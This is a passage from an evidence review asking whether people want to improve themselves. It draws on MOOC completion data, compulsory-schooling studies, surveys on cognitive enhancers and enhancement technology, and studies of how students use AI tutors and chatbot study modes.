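| 2016–17 | 4 | 16 | 56 |
| 2017–18 | 3 | 15 | 46 |

Figures that count everyone who opened a course exaggerate how many people failed. Registering takes a few clicks, and many people only want to look around. Others may learn what they came for and leave. In the median course, about 20 per cent of those who registered opened at least half of the chapters, and 3 per cent earned a certificate.

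The completion rate among people who intended to finish is more informative. They had registered, opened the course and said they meant to complete it, yet around 85 per cent of them did not. Indifference is an unlikely explanation. Some must have had a sensible reason to stop, such as finding the course too hard, too dull or too long. Others presumably meant to return the following week and never did, but the completion data do not distinguish between the two groups.

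People who paid were far more likely to finish, though about half of them still did not. They were probably more motivated to begin with, but paying may also have kept some of them going.

Of the 1.1 million people who took their first course in 2015–16, only 12 per cent signed up for another the following year. People who have taken one course can better judge whether another is worth their time, so this is some evidence that most did not think it was. But someone who needed one course in statistics, for example, may have had no reason to take a second.

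### Why do so many people pay for degrees?

Many people do want to learn, despite the evidence above. The number of students in higher education worldwide has more than doubled since 2000, to well over 200 million, though no law requires them to go. Many families borrow, sell property or give up comforts for years to pay for a child's schooling, and many students work at night to support themselves. These choices are much better evidence that people strongly want education than their answers on a rating scale.

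Much of the explanation may be that people want qualifications and the income that comes with them. The later history of the online courses supports this. After six years of offering free courses to everyone and struggling to get people through them, the providers turned to selling online master's degrees in subjects such as business and data science, where graduates could expect to earn back the fees. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente mention a master's in accounting from Indiana for $21,000 and a business degree from Illinois for $22,000.

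But a degree comes with more than a certificate. It also provides deadlines, classmates and people who notice when a student stops turning up, and most free courses have little of this. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cite research suggesting that advisers, tutors and peers give students their most important support. Some people may therefore pay for a degree because they want to learn and know that they won't do it alone. A better test of what students want would offer the same teaching and support with and without a recognised qualification.

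People report mixed motives for taking courses. In the OECD survey, about half of those who took job-related courses mainly wanted to do their job better or find a better one, and 23 per cent took them mainly out of interest or curiosity. The share whose main aim was to get or renew a certificate has grown by 5 percentage points in about ten years. The question covered only job-related courses, so these figures probably understate how often people learn for pleasure.

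A nurse who studies pharmacology to get a promotion and a higher income still learns pharmacology, so a designer who hopes people will become more capable may not mind why she studied. The motive matters when people can get the reward without learning. If an easier route to a statistics certificate appears, a student who wants only the certificate will take it, while one who wants to understand the subject will still have a reason to study.

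Most of the people who ignored a free course or let a credit lapse were probably not opposed to learning as such, since the growth of higher education shows that many people will study for years when they expect it to change their lives. They may have doubted, often correctly, that the course they were offered would do that. If so, the low take-up of free education has more to do with what is on offer than with a general lack of ambition. This does not settle how many people would want the learning if it brought them no reward.

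### Were people who left school early making a mistake?

When a government raises the school leaving age, some students who would have left have to stay another year. Researchers can also test whether leaving would have been a good choice by comparing these students with slightly older people who were free to leave. If the extra year does the students a lot of good, their wish to leave was a poor guide to their interests.

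Oreopoulos (2007), in *Do dropouts drop out too soon?*, found that an extra year of compulsory schooling raised lifetime wealth by about 15 per cent. Students who had to stay were also less likely to report being unemployed, unhappy or in poor health later on. If leaving was a considered choice, students would have to dislike school enough to give up that much wealth to avoid another year. Oreopoulos concluded that dislike of school alone was unlikely to explain why they left.

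On these figures, many students who left school were making a mistake. They may not have known how much another year was worth, or they may have known but cared too much about getting out of the classroom now. Issues in Science and Technology's *Staying in School* cites a study in which 74 per cent of people who had dropped out said they would stay if they could choose again. This regret does not show which mistake they made, because both misinformed and impatient 16-year-olds may regret leaving by the time they are 30. Some may also overestimate what staying would have done for them.

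Other researchers have found much smaller gains from the same kind of law. In the United States, schools were improving faster in some regions than in others while the leaving age was rising, so people born later might have earned more anyway. *Compulsory Education and the Benefits of Schooling*, by Stephens and Yang, allowed for these regional differences and found that the gains in wages and other outcomes were no longer statistically significant, and many of the estimates were in the opposite direction. *Zero returns to compulsory schooling in Germany*, by Pischke and von Wachter (2008), found that an extra year of school did not raise earnings there. Cygan-Rehm has since shown that small changes to the sample and method alter the German result.

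Britain raised its school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, which kept about half of the children it covered in school for an extra year. *Forced to be Rich* (Devereux and Hart) found that the extra year modestly raised men's earnings but not women's. *The Quality of Lower-Track Education* (Clark, 2022) used new data and found almost no effect on men's or women's earnings. Few of these children stayed until 16, when they could have taken state exams, so most got an extra year of teaching but no qualification. That could explain the small effect if employers pay mainly for qualifications, but Clark points to the schools. More than 95 per cent of the affected students attended lower-track schools, which had large classes and taught a largely practical curriculum.

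In a later chapter, *Would More Compulsory Schooling Help Disadvantaged Youth?*, Oreopoulos notes that the evidence of gains comes from people who were at school many decades ago. Whether leaving early was a mistake probably depends a good deal on the school. Some of the British teenagers who wanted to leave at 14 may have wanted an education, but correctly judged that another year at their school would not teach them much.

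## Do people take drugs and procedures that promise a better mind?

*Cognitive enhancers*, the drugs and procedures that healthy people use to improve their attention, memory or reasoning, are a useful test of whether people want to improve, because swallowing a pill takes almost no effort. Someone who wants to learn statistics may still miss an evening class because they are tired or keep putting off signing up. But if a pill reliably made people think better and most of them refused it, laziness would not explain the refusal.

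The best-known drugs of this kind are methylphenidate (Ritalin), mixed amphetamine salts (Adderall) and modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and modafinil for the sleep disorder narcolepsy.

### How many healthy people use them?

Maier, Ferris and Winstock (2018) studied 15 countries using the Global Drug Survey, an anonymous online questionnaire. According to Scientific American, 14 per cent of respondents in 2017 had used stimulants in the previous year to improve their memory or concentration, up from 5 per cent in 2015.

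The rate among the general public is probably much lower. The study counted illegal stimulants such as cocaine, and people who choose to fill in a questionnaire about drugs tend to be interested in drugs. Maier acknowledged this bias in Scientific American's article, but said that studies of the general population find similar rates. American figures suggest lower rates. *The Issue of “Smart Drugs” on the Example of Modafinil* reports that about 2 per cent of American adults misused prescription stimulants around 2015, including people who took them to get high. *Beyond attention* cites a count of more than 5 million American users in 2018, again about 2 per cent of adults.

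The same paper reports United States estimates ranging from 2.1 to 58.7 per cent, depending on the sample. How a study recruits participants can by itself produce a very high figure. For *Perceived cognitive performance in off‐prescription users of modafinil and methylphenidate*, Teodorini, Rycroft and Smith‐Spark (2024) advertised on internet forums, and 58 per cent of their 249 respondents used modafinil, methylphenidate or both without a prescription. The sample suited their comparison of users with non-users, but it does not show how common use is.

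The definition of an enhancer affects the estimates almost as much. Maier, Liakoni and colleagues (2015), in *Swiss University Students' Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement*, found that 22 per cent of students had ever taken something to improve their mental performance. But this included alcohol and other recreational drugs, and only 12 per cent had used prescription drugs. Only about a tenth of the students invited took part. More recently, *Investigating cognitive-enhancing supplement use among students at a Dutch life science university* found that 11.5 per cent of 287 students said they had ever used "cognitive-enhancing supplements". It cautions that some studies of such products count coffee and energy drinks and others do not.

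Use also varies between countries. *Use and Propensity to Use Substances as Cognitive Enhancers*, a survey of Italian medical students, cites rates of about 1 per cent among German students and 18 per cent among American ones. Part of the difference may come from access, since students who have never tried an enhancer often say they couldn't get one. Probably no more than a few per cent of adults take prescription drugs to think better, and perhaps one student in ten has tried it.

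Caffeine is far more popular. In the Italian survey, 75 per cent of students had used some substance as a cognitive enhancer in the previous 30 days, mostly coffee and other readily available products. Very few had taken prescription stimulants. People drink coffee for other reasons too, but these students said they were using it to help them think. So most of them had no general objection to taking a drug to help with their work, at least when it was cheap, legal and familiar.

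### Do the drugs work?

The evidence that prescription stimulants help healthy people is mixed. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) reviewed research on caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil and concluded that they worked no better than sleep, exercise or computer-based training. An earlier trial, *Enhancement stimulants* (2013), compared Adderall with a placebo and found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and other abilities. A few studies have found that modafinil improves thinking, and *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”* notes that the gains are larger in people who are short of sleep.

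Most trials use simple laboratory tests. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) wanted a task closer to the problems people face at work, such as planning a delivery route. They gave 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one in each of four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew which treatment it was. In each session, participants had to fill a virtual knapsack with the most valuable set of items whose total weight stayed under a limit. There are so many combinations that doing well takes a systematic approach.

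The drugs made people try harder but did not improve their results. Participants found the best solution about half the time with or without a drug, and the drugs slightly lowered the average value of their knapsacks. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine. With all three drugs, each move added less value, and first attempts were closer to random.

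People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa. This finding needs more caution because methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act on the brain in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. With only 40 participants, some of these individual patterns may be flukes.

The study tested a single dose and a single kind of puzzle, so it can't settle whether the drugs are useful. Many students may want help staying awake over dull reading, where extra effort could be valuable even if its quality is lower. But the result suggests one way people could overrate these drugs, because working longer and harder may feel like working better.

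Refusing such a drug is therefore weak evidence that someone does not want to improve, since even a person who would love a better memory has good reason to refuse. The benefit is small or doubtful. Modafinil's common side effects include anxiety, insomnia and an irregular heartbeat, and supplying it without a prescription is illegal in Britain.

Taking the drug is also weak evidence that someone wants to improve, because its effects wear off. A student who takes Ritalin to finish an essay by morning may care only about the essay.

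### What if the improvement were certain?

Real drugs have weak effects, but surveys can ask people to imagine an enhancement that works. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 78 per cent of Americans said they would not want a computer chip in their brain that let them process information better, and 20 per cent said they would. When Pew asked in 2016 about a chip that would give people a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information", about two-thirds said no. YouGov's *Computer chip technology* found similar interest across 17 countries and territories, where 20 per cent would consider having a chip implanted.

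Many of Pew's respondents may have been refusing the surgery or the risk. About half thought that unwanted changes to the brain would happen "a lot" if such chips became common, and only 24 per cent thought the chips would improve people's decisions. The chips would be more acceptable to 53 per cent if they didn't require surgery, and to 59 per cent if users could switch the effects on and off. Support was much higher for medical uses, with 77 per cent favouring implants to help paralysed people move and 64 per cent favouring using them to treat mental decline in old age.

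But a majority also objected on principle. Asked to choose between two statements, 63 per cent said that using the chips to improve thinking would be "meddling with nature", while 35 per cent said that people are always trying to better themselves and this was no different. Even among the least religious respondents, about half chose "meddling with nature".

Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, tried to separate objections in principle from concerns about risk. In October 2025 they surveyed 5,556 American adults. Each read about an imaginary implant or gene edit that would improve their skin, their resistance to infection, or their memory and concentration. The description gave a 1 per cent chance of side effects, which it called mild for some respondents and severe for others.

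About 51 per cent of those offered better memory and concentration said they would accept. The researchers asked those who refused whether a higher salary would change their minds, and let them name any rise up to a doubling of their pay. About 33 per cent of everyone offered this technology, or roughly two-thirds of those who had refused, said they would refuse whatever the benefit.

The researchers also told some respondents that the technology would restore an ability to normal, and others that it would raise the ability above normal. Across all three kinds of technology, the promise of above-normal ability lowered acceptance by 5.5 percentage points, about as much as replacing mild side effects such as nausea with severe ones such as neurological damage. The share who would refuse the technology however large the benefit rose by 8 points, compared with 3.5 points for severe side effects.

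Immordino and colleagues take this as a sign that many people refuse on principle. The reasons respondents gave in their own words partly support this. Of those who would never accept, 26 per cent mentioned moral boundaries, human nature or religion, more than five times the share among those who would accept. But part of the effect has a simpler explanation. The "restoring" version of the cognitive technology was for people impaired by injury or disability, so respondents who read it may have imagined needing the technology much more. And someone who turns down a doubled salary may not care much about money, and might accept for a different benefit.

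Half of this sample would accept, compared with only a fifth of Pew's, and it is hard to say why. The gap could reflect any of several differences between the surveys. Pew asked about a chip in the brain several years earlier, while Immordino and colleagues described the benefits for study and work in some detail and recruited from a commercial survey panel. People can also say yes to an imaginary device without having to do anything, so neither figure is a forecast of how many would go through with it.

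### Does it matter how the improvement comes about?

A fairer test would hold the benefit fixed and change only the method. Meyer, Tan and colleagues came close in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023). They asked Americans to imagine raising a child's chance of getting into a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. The three methods were a preparation course for the SAT (an American college entrance exam), *polygenic screening* and editing an embryo's genes. Polygenic screening uses many small genetic differences to predict how embryos will turn out, so that parents can choose between them. For the two genetic methods, respondents had to assume that they were already using IVF and that the service was safe.

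UW Medicine's *Poll* reports that 68 per cent of respondents were willing to use the course, 38 per cent the screening and 28 per cent the gene editing. The gain was the same each time, so indifference to it cannot explain the 30-point gap between the course and the screening. Many people who wanted the gain for their child objected to the genetic method or did not trust it, even when the researchers told them it was safe. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports that 48 per cent of respondents had no moral objection to screening, so some of those who would not use it had other reasons.

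These answers may not be very stable. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) found high approval of screening in general, but people who read about the possible problems before answering approved less often. Most of the change was towards uncertainty rather than disapproval. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Meyer and colleagues caution that a short survey on an unfamiliar technology is no substitute for considered judgement. Evidence from real choices may follow, since an American company was preparing to let parents select embryos for IQ, according to *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*.

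Choosing for a child is also different from choosing for oneself. A parent who pays for an exam course does not have to sit through it, and a parent who selects an embryo does not have to change at all. Embryo selection determines which child is born, so it does not make any existing person cleverer. Someone could want a clever child but be content with their own mind, or want to improve themselves but think it wrong to select children. The study is therefore better evidence about which methods people accept than about how much they want to improve themselves.

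### Do people fear becoming someone else?

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, tested whether people are put off by improvements that might make them feel like a different person. In four studies, they asked healthy young people about taking drugs to improve various traits, and about how fundamental each trait was to who they were. *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) ranks 19 of these traits by how fundamental they seemed. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness ranked lowest, self-control and creativity were in the middle, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness ranked highest. People were much more reluctant to take a drug for traits they considered fundamental.

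The economist Robin Hanson took this to show that the more people identify with a trait, the less they want to improve it. A blog post, *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (2009), objected that people who refuse a pill for empathy may still want to be more empathetic. The study supports this objection. In one part, participants could say that they would take a pill to get better at something, that they wished they were better at it but would not take a pill, or that they did not want to be better. According to the post, not wanting to be better accounted for only 25 per cent of the reluctance. Fear of changing who they fundamentally were accounted for 40 per cent, and this fear was closely tied to how fundamental the trait seemed.

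The 25 per cent figure probably underestimates indifference in general, because Riis and colleagues deliberately chose traits that they expected many people to want to improve. But the figure fits the personality surveys, in which people most often wish to be calmer and less anxious. Mood, relaxation and emotional recovery were all in the more fundamental half of the list. Many people therefore seem to want kinds of change that they would not accept from a pill.

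Fear of becoming someone else can't explain all the refusals, though. People see memory and concentration as fairly superficial traits, yet a third of the Americans whom Immordino and colleagues offered an improvement in both would refuse it at any salary. Some of them may simply not want it. But people who would refuse any of the technologies, whatever the benefit, also chose concerns from a fixed list. The most common were playing God, human nature and identity, and unintended consequences, each chosen by 46 to 48 per cent. "Human nature and identity" combines a worry about the self with a worry about what is natural, so we can't tell from the survey how much each contributes.

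Someone who refuses a drug for self-control might still welcome practice, teaching or a gradual change in habits. But none of these studies offered people a choice between a pill and a slower way of developing the same trait.

Riis and colleagues did find that wording could overcome the reluctance. When an advertising slogan described a drug as enabling people to be who they really were, rather than as enhancing them, people became more interested in improving a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to improve less fundamental ones. This is encouraging for Yudkowsky's idea of helping people become "more the people we wished we were", since people may accept deep changes that they see as their own. But if a slogan can change whether people see the result as themselves or as someone else, without changing what the drug does, their first reaction to an offer is a poor guide to which changes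 they would endorse after thinking about it.

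## Offered an AI tutor, do students learn with it or ask for the answer?

An AI tutor can help students improve only if they study. It can explain a topic, set problems and respond to each mistake at any hour, and a student who is confused does not have to admit it to another person.

Some AI tutoring software only teaches, so researchers can learn a good deal by counting how many students use it. General assistants such as ChatGPT can explain how to write an essay or write it for the student, so what students ask for matters more. *Tutoring use* means using an AI to gain understanding or skill, for example by asking for hints, explanations or practice. *Answer-getting* means using it to get a finished answer or product.

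### Do young children use the AI tutor their school provides?

Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two randomised trials to see whether a human helper would get children to spend more time with an AI reading tutor. The trials involved 355 American primary school pupils, more than 80 per cent of them from poor families. The plan was for 174 pupils in one district to use the tutor in after-school programmes and 181 in another to use it during the school day, with at least two half-hour sessions a week in both. Some pupils used the tutor alone, while others used it in small groups with a helper who encouraged them but did not teach reading.

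Among pupils working alone, 39 per cent in the after-school programmes and 47 per cent in the school-day trial never logged on. Including those pupils, average use was about 2 minutes a week after school and 5 minutes in school, against a target of 60. A helper added about 1 minute a week after school, which could be chance, and about 4 minutes in school, even though sessions with helpers set aside 15 minutes for the tutor instead of 30. Helpers did not clearly increase the share of pupils who ever logged on.

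Most of this can't be treated as the children's choice, because the pupils were in the first five years of school and adults ran the sessions. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* reports that the researchers don't know why so many pupils stayed away, and that teachers may have given them other work, which may have been good for them.

The pattern of use also suggests that the adults were responsible for how little pupils used the tutor. In the weeks when pupils in the school-day trial used it, they averaged 26 minutes, close to one full session. But pupils used it in only four or five weeks on average, in trials lasting 14 to 31 weeks. Children who disliked the tutor would more likely have logged on most weeks and given up early. It looks more as if sessions either ran in full or didn't happen. The after-school pupils averaged only 13 minutes in the weeks they used it,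 so some of them may have chosen to stop.

Other school programmes have had similar trouble. According to K-12 Dive, schools in an Indiana pilot used their AI tutors less than they had said they would, partly because the state launched it quickly and some schools finished their training late. So low use in primary schools is better evidence of how schools introduce software than of what children want. Even six-year-olds who do refuse a reading lesson have little idea how reading well would help them.

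### What do older pupils type to a tutor that won't give answers?

Khanmigo is a chatbot from Khan Academy, a non-profit that provides free online lessons. It appears beside maths exercises, withholds the answers, and responds with hints and questions. It had 700,000 users in 380 American school districts in the 2024–25 school year, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), but we can infer little from that figure about how much each of them used it.

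In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the AI tutor Khanmigo for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The pupils were behind in maths and had to attend. The sessions removed many of the usual obstacles to using a tutor, because the school had already set aside the time, a teacher was in the room, and Khanmigo was one click away.

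The pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week on average. Their maths scores rose slightly, about as much as other research would predict from the exercises alone. But most pupils rarely talked to Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages from the second year to records of their exercises. Of these pupils, 96 per cent had messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised. Even when pupils made a mistake, the median pupil sent a message only 17 per cent of the time.

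Of the messages pupils did send, 39 per cent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number with no explanation. Another 24 per cent were clicks on ready-made prompts, such as a request to check an answer. Only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, such as asking what "perpendicular" means or explaining why an angle had to be 60 degrees. About 13 per cent were minimal replies such as "idk", and 9 per cent had nothing to do with maths, including a request for an essay on the history of pizza.

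The bare answers are hard to interpret. A pupil who types only "48" may want to get the conversation over with. But Khanmigo is designed to ask questions, and a pupil who answers them is using it as intended.

Outright requests for the answer were fairly rare, perhaps because pupils soon learned that Khanmigo would refuse. They fall within the 13 per cent of messages that were minimal. In one exchange the paper paraphrases, a pupil demanded the answer because the problem already counted as wrong, so there was no point in doing it again. That makes sense if the goal is a good score rather than understanding the mistake.

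Oreopoulos and Low attribute the low use partly to a lack of interest in learning and partly to habits such as relying on routine and avoiding help. The message records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations or rule out more innocent ones. Some pupils may have spotted their own mistakes and had no need to ask, and others may have asked the teacher, since the groups were small. Khan Academy's leaders have said students often struggled to put their questions into words, which is especially hard for pupils who don't know where they went wrong.

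In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself when a pupil started an exercise. If pupils had wanted help but never got round to opening the chat, they should then have sent more messages. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change. Changing the default worked far better for workplace pensions, but a pupil with an open chat window still has to think of something to type.

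Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically throughout practice. Its leaders have described the original version as "a non-event" for most students.

### Do college students use AI tutors by choice?

College students have more freedom than schoolchildren to ignore a tutor. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) followed 11,406 college students at several institutions and found that 61 per cent used an AI tutor at least once. The median user had five conversations with it. The number of users peaked early in the term and then declined, although some students used it more as the term went on. Students in science, technology, engineering and maths were 20 percentage points less likely than others to try it.

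This is much higher than the 19 per cent of Californian pupils who logged on to free human tutors, though these students were older and the service was different. Many still seem to have tried the AI tutor out of curiosity and not found it worth using regularly.

Students may also ignore an official tool because they don't know about it or already use another. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont. More than 80 per cent used AI, mostly ChatGPT, but only 10 per cent knew that the college gave them free access to Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Someone counting Copilot log-ins would have badly underestimated the students' interest in AI.

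In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students used an AI-supported worked example that the researchers had assigned, and they rated it favourably. When they could later choose their own materials for a course task, few chose it. They had already used it, so ignorance can't explain the result. The paper suggests that students weighed the effort against how much it would help with the immediate task, but it did not measure this. A designer who looked only at the students' stated preferences, their ratings, would have expected the tool to be popular, but their later choices revealed a different preference.

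Using an AI tutor can also replace other study. In a randomised trial of 2,379 undergraduates by Liu, Sweet and colleagues (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*), students with access to an AI tutor were much less active in their courses' online learning systems. So the number of tutoring sessions may overstate how much an AI tutor increases total study.

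### How much of what people ask chatbots is learning?

AI companies use AI models to sort the conversations people have with their chatbots. Estimates of how much of this activity is learning range from 2 to 70 per cent, largely because the studies count different things and different people.

A study involving OpenAI sorted nearly a million ChatGPT messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. The economist David Deming, a co-author, told Harvard Gazette (2025) that a model labelled each message, including whether it asked for tutoring or teaching. The newsletter post *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* gives the results. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) summarises Anthropic's own figures on how people use Claude. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like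 You Wish They Did* (2026) looks only at students, comparing StudyChat, an unrestricted chatbot, with educational chatbots that limit what students can get from them.

| Source | What counts as learning | Share that counts |
|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* | Messages whose main topic, out of 24, is "Tutoring and Teaching" | 10 per cent of messages |
| Business Data Solutions | Conversations labelled "learning", one of five ways of working with Claude | 21 per cent for newer users, 25 per cent for those who joined at least six months earlier |
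| *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* | Conversations in which the user is trying to learn, understand or acquire knowledge | 70 per cent of conversations |
| *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* | Students' conversations that explore ideas instead of seeking direct answers | 2 per cent on StudyChat, 15.5 per cent on restricted chatbots |

The 70 per cent figure depends on a very loose test, which excludes only conversations that are purely about getting a task done, with no teaching or explanation. A conversation in which someone asks why their code keeps crashing, and only wants it to work, could easily pass. The 10 per cent figure is probably too low as a measure of learning, because each message can have only one topic and requests for facts have their own. A student looking up dates for a history exam would probably be counted as seeking information.

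Most of these figures also include people who are not studying anything. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coursework made up 12 per cent of conversations on Claude's website and app in February 2026, down from 19 per cent the previous November. Anthropic attributes the fall partly to winter holidays and an influx of casual users. Adults who ask a chatbot to draft an email are usually not avoiding learning how to write one, so a low share of learning among all users is weak evidence about whether people want to improve.

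People may become less likely to simply hand over a task as they gain experience with AI. Business Data Solutions reports that longer-term users of Claude did so in 29 per cent of conversations, compared with 38 per cent for newer users. The longer-term users may have learned that they get more out of Claude by working with it. But people who are still using Claude after six months may have been different from the start.

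In its 2025 education report, Anthropic sorted students' conversations with Claude by whether the student wanted to solve a problem or to produce something, such as an essay. It also sorted them by whether the conversation was "direct", with little back-and-forth, or "collaborative". The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* reports that each of the four combinations made up 23 to 29 per cent of conversations, and that 47 per cent were direct.

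Some students plainly used direct requests to get answers rather than to learn. They had Claude answer multiple-choice questions on machine learning, for example, or reword assignments to get past plagiarism detectors. But students can also learn from a direct conversation, as when one asks what a standard deviation is, understands the reply and leaves. And a long conversation may involve little learning. The Decoder points out that even when Claude explained probability problems step by step, it was doing much of the thinking. So 47 per cent is only a rough guide to the share of conversations in which students were just getting answers.

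*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* comes closer to measuring what students wanted. The gap between 2 and 15.5 per cent suggests that students explore ideas less when a chatbot will give them the answer. But the platforms may have served different students and courses, so the restrictions may not explain the whole gap. Even on the restricted platforms, most conversations were not exploratory.

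The study also found that when a chatbot offered students guidance instead of an answer, 49 per cent ignored the guidance, 21 per cent reworded their question to get round it, and 18 per cent asked directly for the answer. Students learn from a hint only if they use it, so a tutor that offers hints can still be just a slower way to get an answer.

The same students also moved from exploring ideas towards extracting answers when assessments came round. This counts against the idea that some students want to learn and others don't. A student may want to understand statistics in October but by December want only to hand in the assignment. An AI that observed the student only in December would get a misleading picture of what they want.

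### What do students say they use AI for?

Researchers can ask students in a survey why they use AI, which they can only infer from logs. *AI is changing how students learn* (McQuiston, 2025) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,000 American college students. The researchers distinguished "executive help", meaning a fast solution with minimal effort, from "instrumental help", meaning using AI to clarify concepts, build skills and learn independently. Most students used AI for executive help, though McQuiston does not say how large the majority was.

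Students whose professors encouraged them to use AI thoughtfully were significantly more likely to use it to learn. The survey can't show that the encouragement caused this, because professors who talk to students about AI may also set work that rewards understanding, and keen students may choose those professors' courses or remember their advice better. But the Californian tutoring trial also suggests that encouragement can work, since messages sent to both parents and students raised the number who logged on. If encouragement does work, many students who settle for a quick answer are not firmly opposed to learning.

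The Middlebury survey at first seemed to show the opposite of the Californian one. IZA, an economics research institute, headed its summary of an early version with the claim that students primarily use AI to enhance learning. On average, 61 per cent used AI for tasks the researchers classed as "augmentation", where it works with the student, and 42 per cent for "automation", where it does the work for them.

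The paper's December 2026 revision no longer supports that conclusion. Contractor and Reyes asked 51 undergraduates and 50 college instructors from outside Middlebury to judge each of ten tasks. About 62 per cent said AI works with the student when it explains a concept, but only 22 per cent said so when it summarises a text. These were the two most common uses at Middlebury, with 85 per cent of AI users asking for explanations and 79 per cent for summaries. Contractor and Reyes then used these judgements to weight the tasks, leaving the Middlebury students' answers unchanged. Average use was 54 per cent for augmentation and 52 per cent for automation, so the apparent preference for learning almost disappeared.

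Even this method can't show whether a student reads a summary before tackling a difficult article or instead of reading it. The judges also disagreed by occupation. On average across the tasks, 49 per cent of the undergraduates said AI works with the student, compared with 40 per cent of the instructors.

Students may not report their own use accurately either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 Middlebury students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use AI if they wished, and the researchers kept the ChatGPT logs. In the logs, 29 per cent of the students with access had ChatGPT draft text, but only 17 per cent later said so. The gap was smaller for explanations, which 56 per cent asked for and 46 per cent reported asking for. So the survey's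 finding that 25 per cent of AI users have it write essays is probably an underestimate.

The experiment also gives the best direct evidence of what students choose when a chatbot will either help them learn or do the work for them. About 70 per cent of those with access used ChatGPT. Of these, 61 per cent worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, 9 per cent had it do the work for them, and 27 per cent did both. So most students with access used it as a tutor at least some of the time, although they were free to ask for a finished essay.

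But the setting favoured learning. The researchers told students that their main task was to learn the topic, and that their performance on tests and essays would earn them tickets in a prize draw. Staff were in the room throughout. A student working alone at midnight on an essay due in the morning has much less reason to ask for an explanation. In the survey, some students said they used AI as a tutor when their teachers weren't available, while others said they used it to save time when work piled up.

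### Do people turn on a chatbot's study mode?

The main chatbots now have settings that make them act more like tutors. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes two of them. ChatGPT's Study Mode guides students step by step with questions and hints instead of showing the full answer, and Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks students' understanding with short questions. Anthropic's *Navigating AI in higher education together* describes a similar mode for Claude, which asks questions that help students find answers themselves.

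OpenAI launched Study Mode in July 2025, and students who want only the answer can leave it off. At the launch, Leah Belsky, the company's vice-president of education, told reporters that learning was the top use of ChatGPT. Her claim is true only if learning is defined more broadly than it was for the 10 per cent figure. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team accepts that people can use the standard version of ChatGPT as an "answer machine".

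Students who try a study mode and go back to the standard version may have good reasons. *TeachLM* (2025) tested all three companies' study modes on subjects ranging from quadratic equations to Latin and black holes. The chatbots spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew or wanted to achieve, and when they did ask, they seldom appeared to use the reply. A student who already understands the basics would reasonably lose patience with a tutor that insists on covering them. The companies may have since fixed some of these problems.

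None of the three companies appears to have published figures on how many people turn these modes on. Such figures would be useful because turning on a study mode is good evidence of a second-order desire. The student expects to want the answer but would prefer to work for it, so they ask the chatbot to withhold what they could have at once. It would also help to know how many of these students switch back when they get stuck or a deadline approaches.

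OpenAI says in *Introducing study mode* that it plans to train this behaviour into its main models once it has learned what works. If it does, hints will replace answers as the default, and students who want the answer will have to ask for it. The experience with Khanmigo suggests that changing the default may not be enough to make students engage, though some who would never have looked for a study mode may find they like it.

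The closest available figures come from *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), a study of three computer science courses whose AI assistant had general, homework and practice modes. About 54 per cent of conversations took place in homework mode. Students made the least use of practice mode, which is the one they would choose to get better at something without an assignment to finish. But the assistant prompted students to switch to homework mode whenever they asked a homework question in another mode, and it never prompted them to switch to practice mode. Some students may hardly have noticed it.

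## What does taking the answer cost, and do people mind?

Taking a finished answer from a chatbot is often harmless, as when an adult has one draft a routine email. It is an argument against designing AI to give people what they choose only if it deprives them of something they care about, such as a skill they wanted or a place on a course. That depends on whether people who take the answer learn less and whether they mind.

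### Did students learn less once they could copy the answers?

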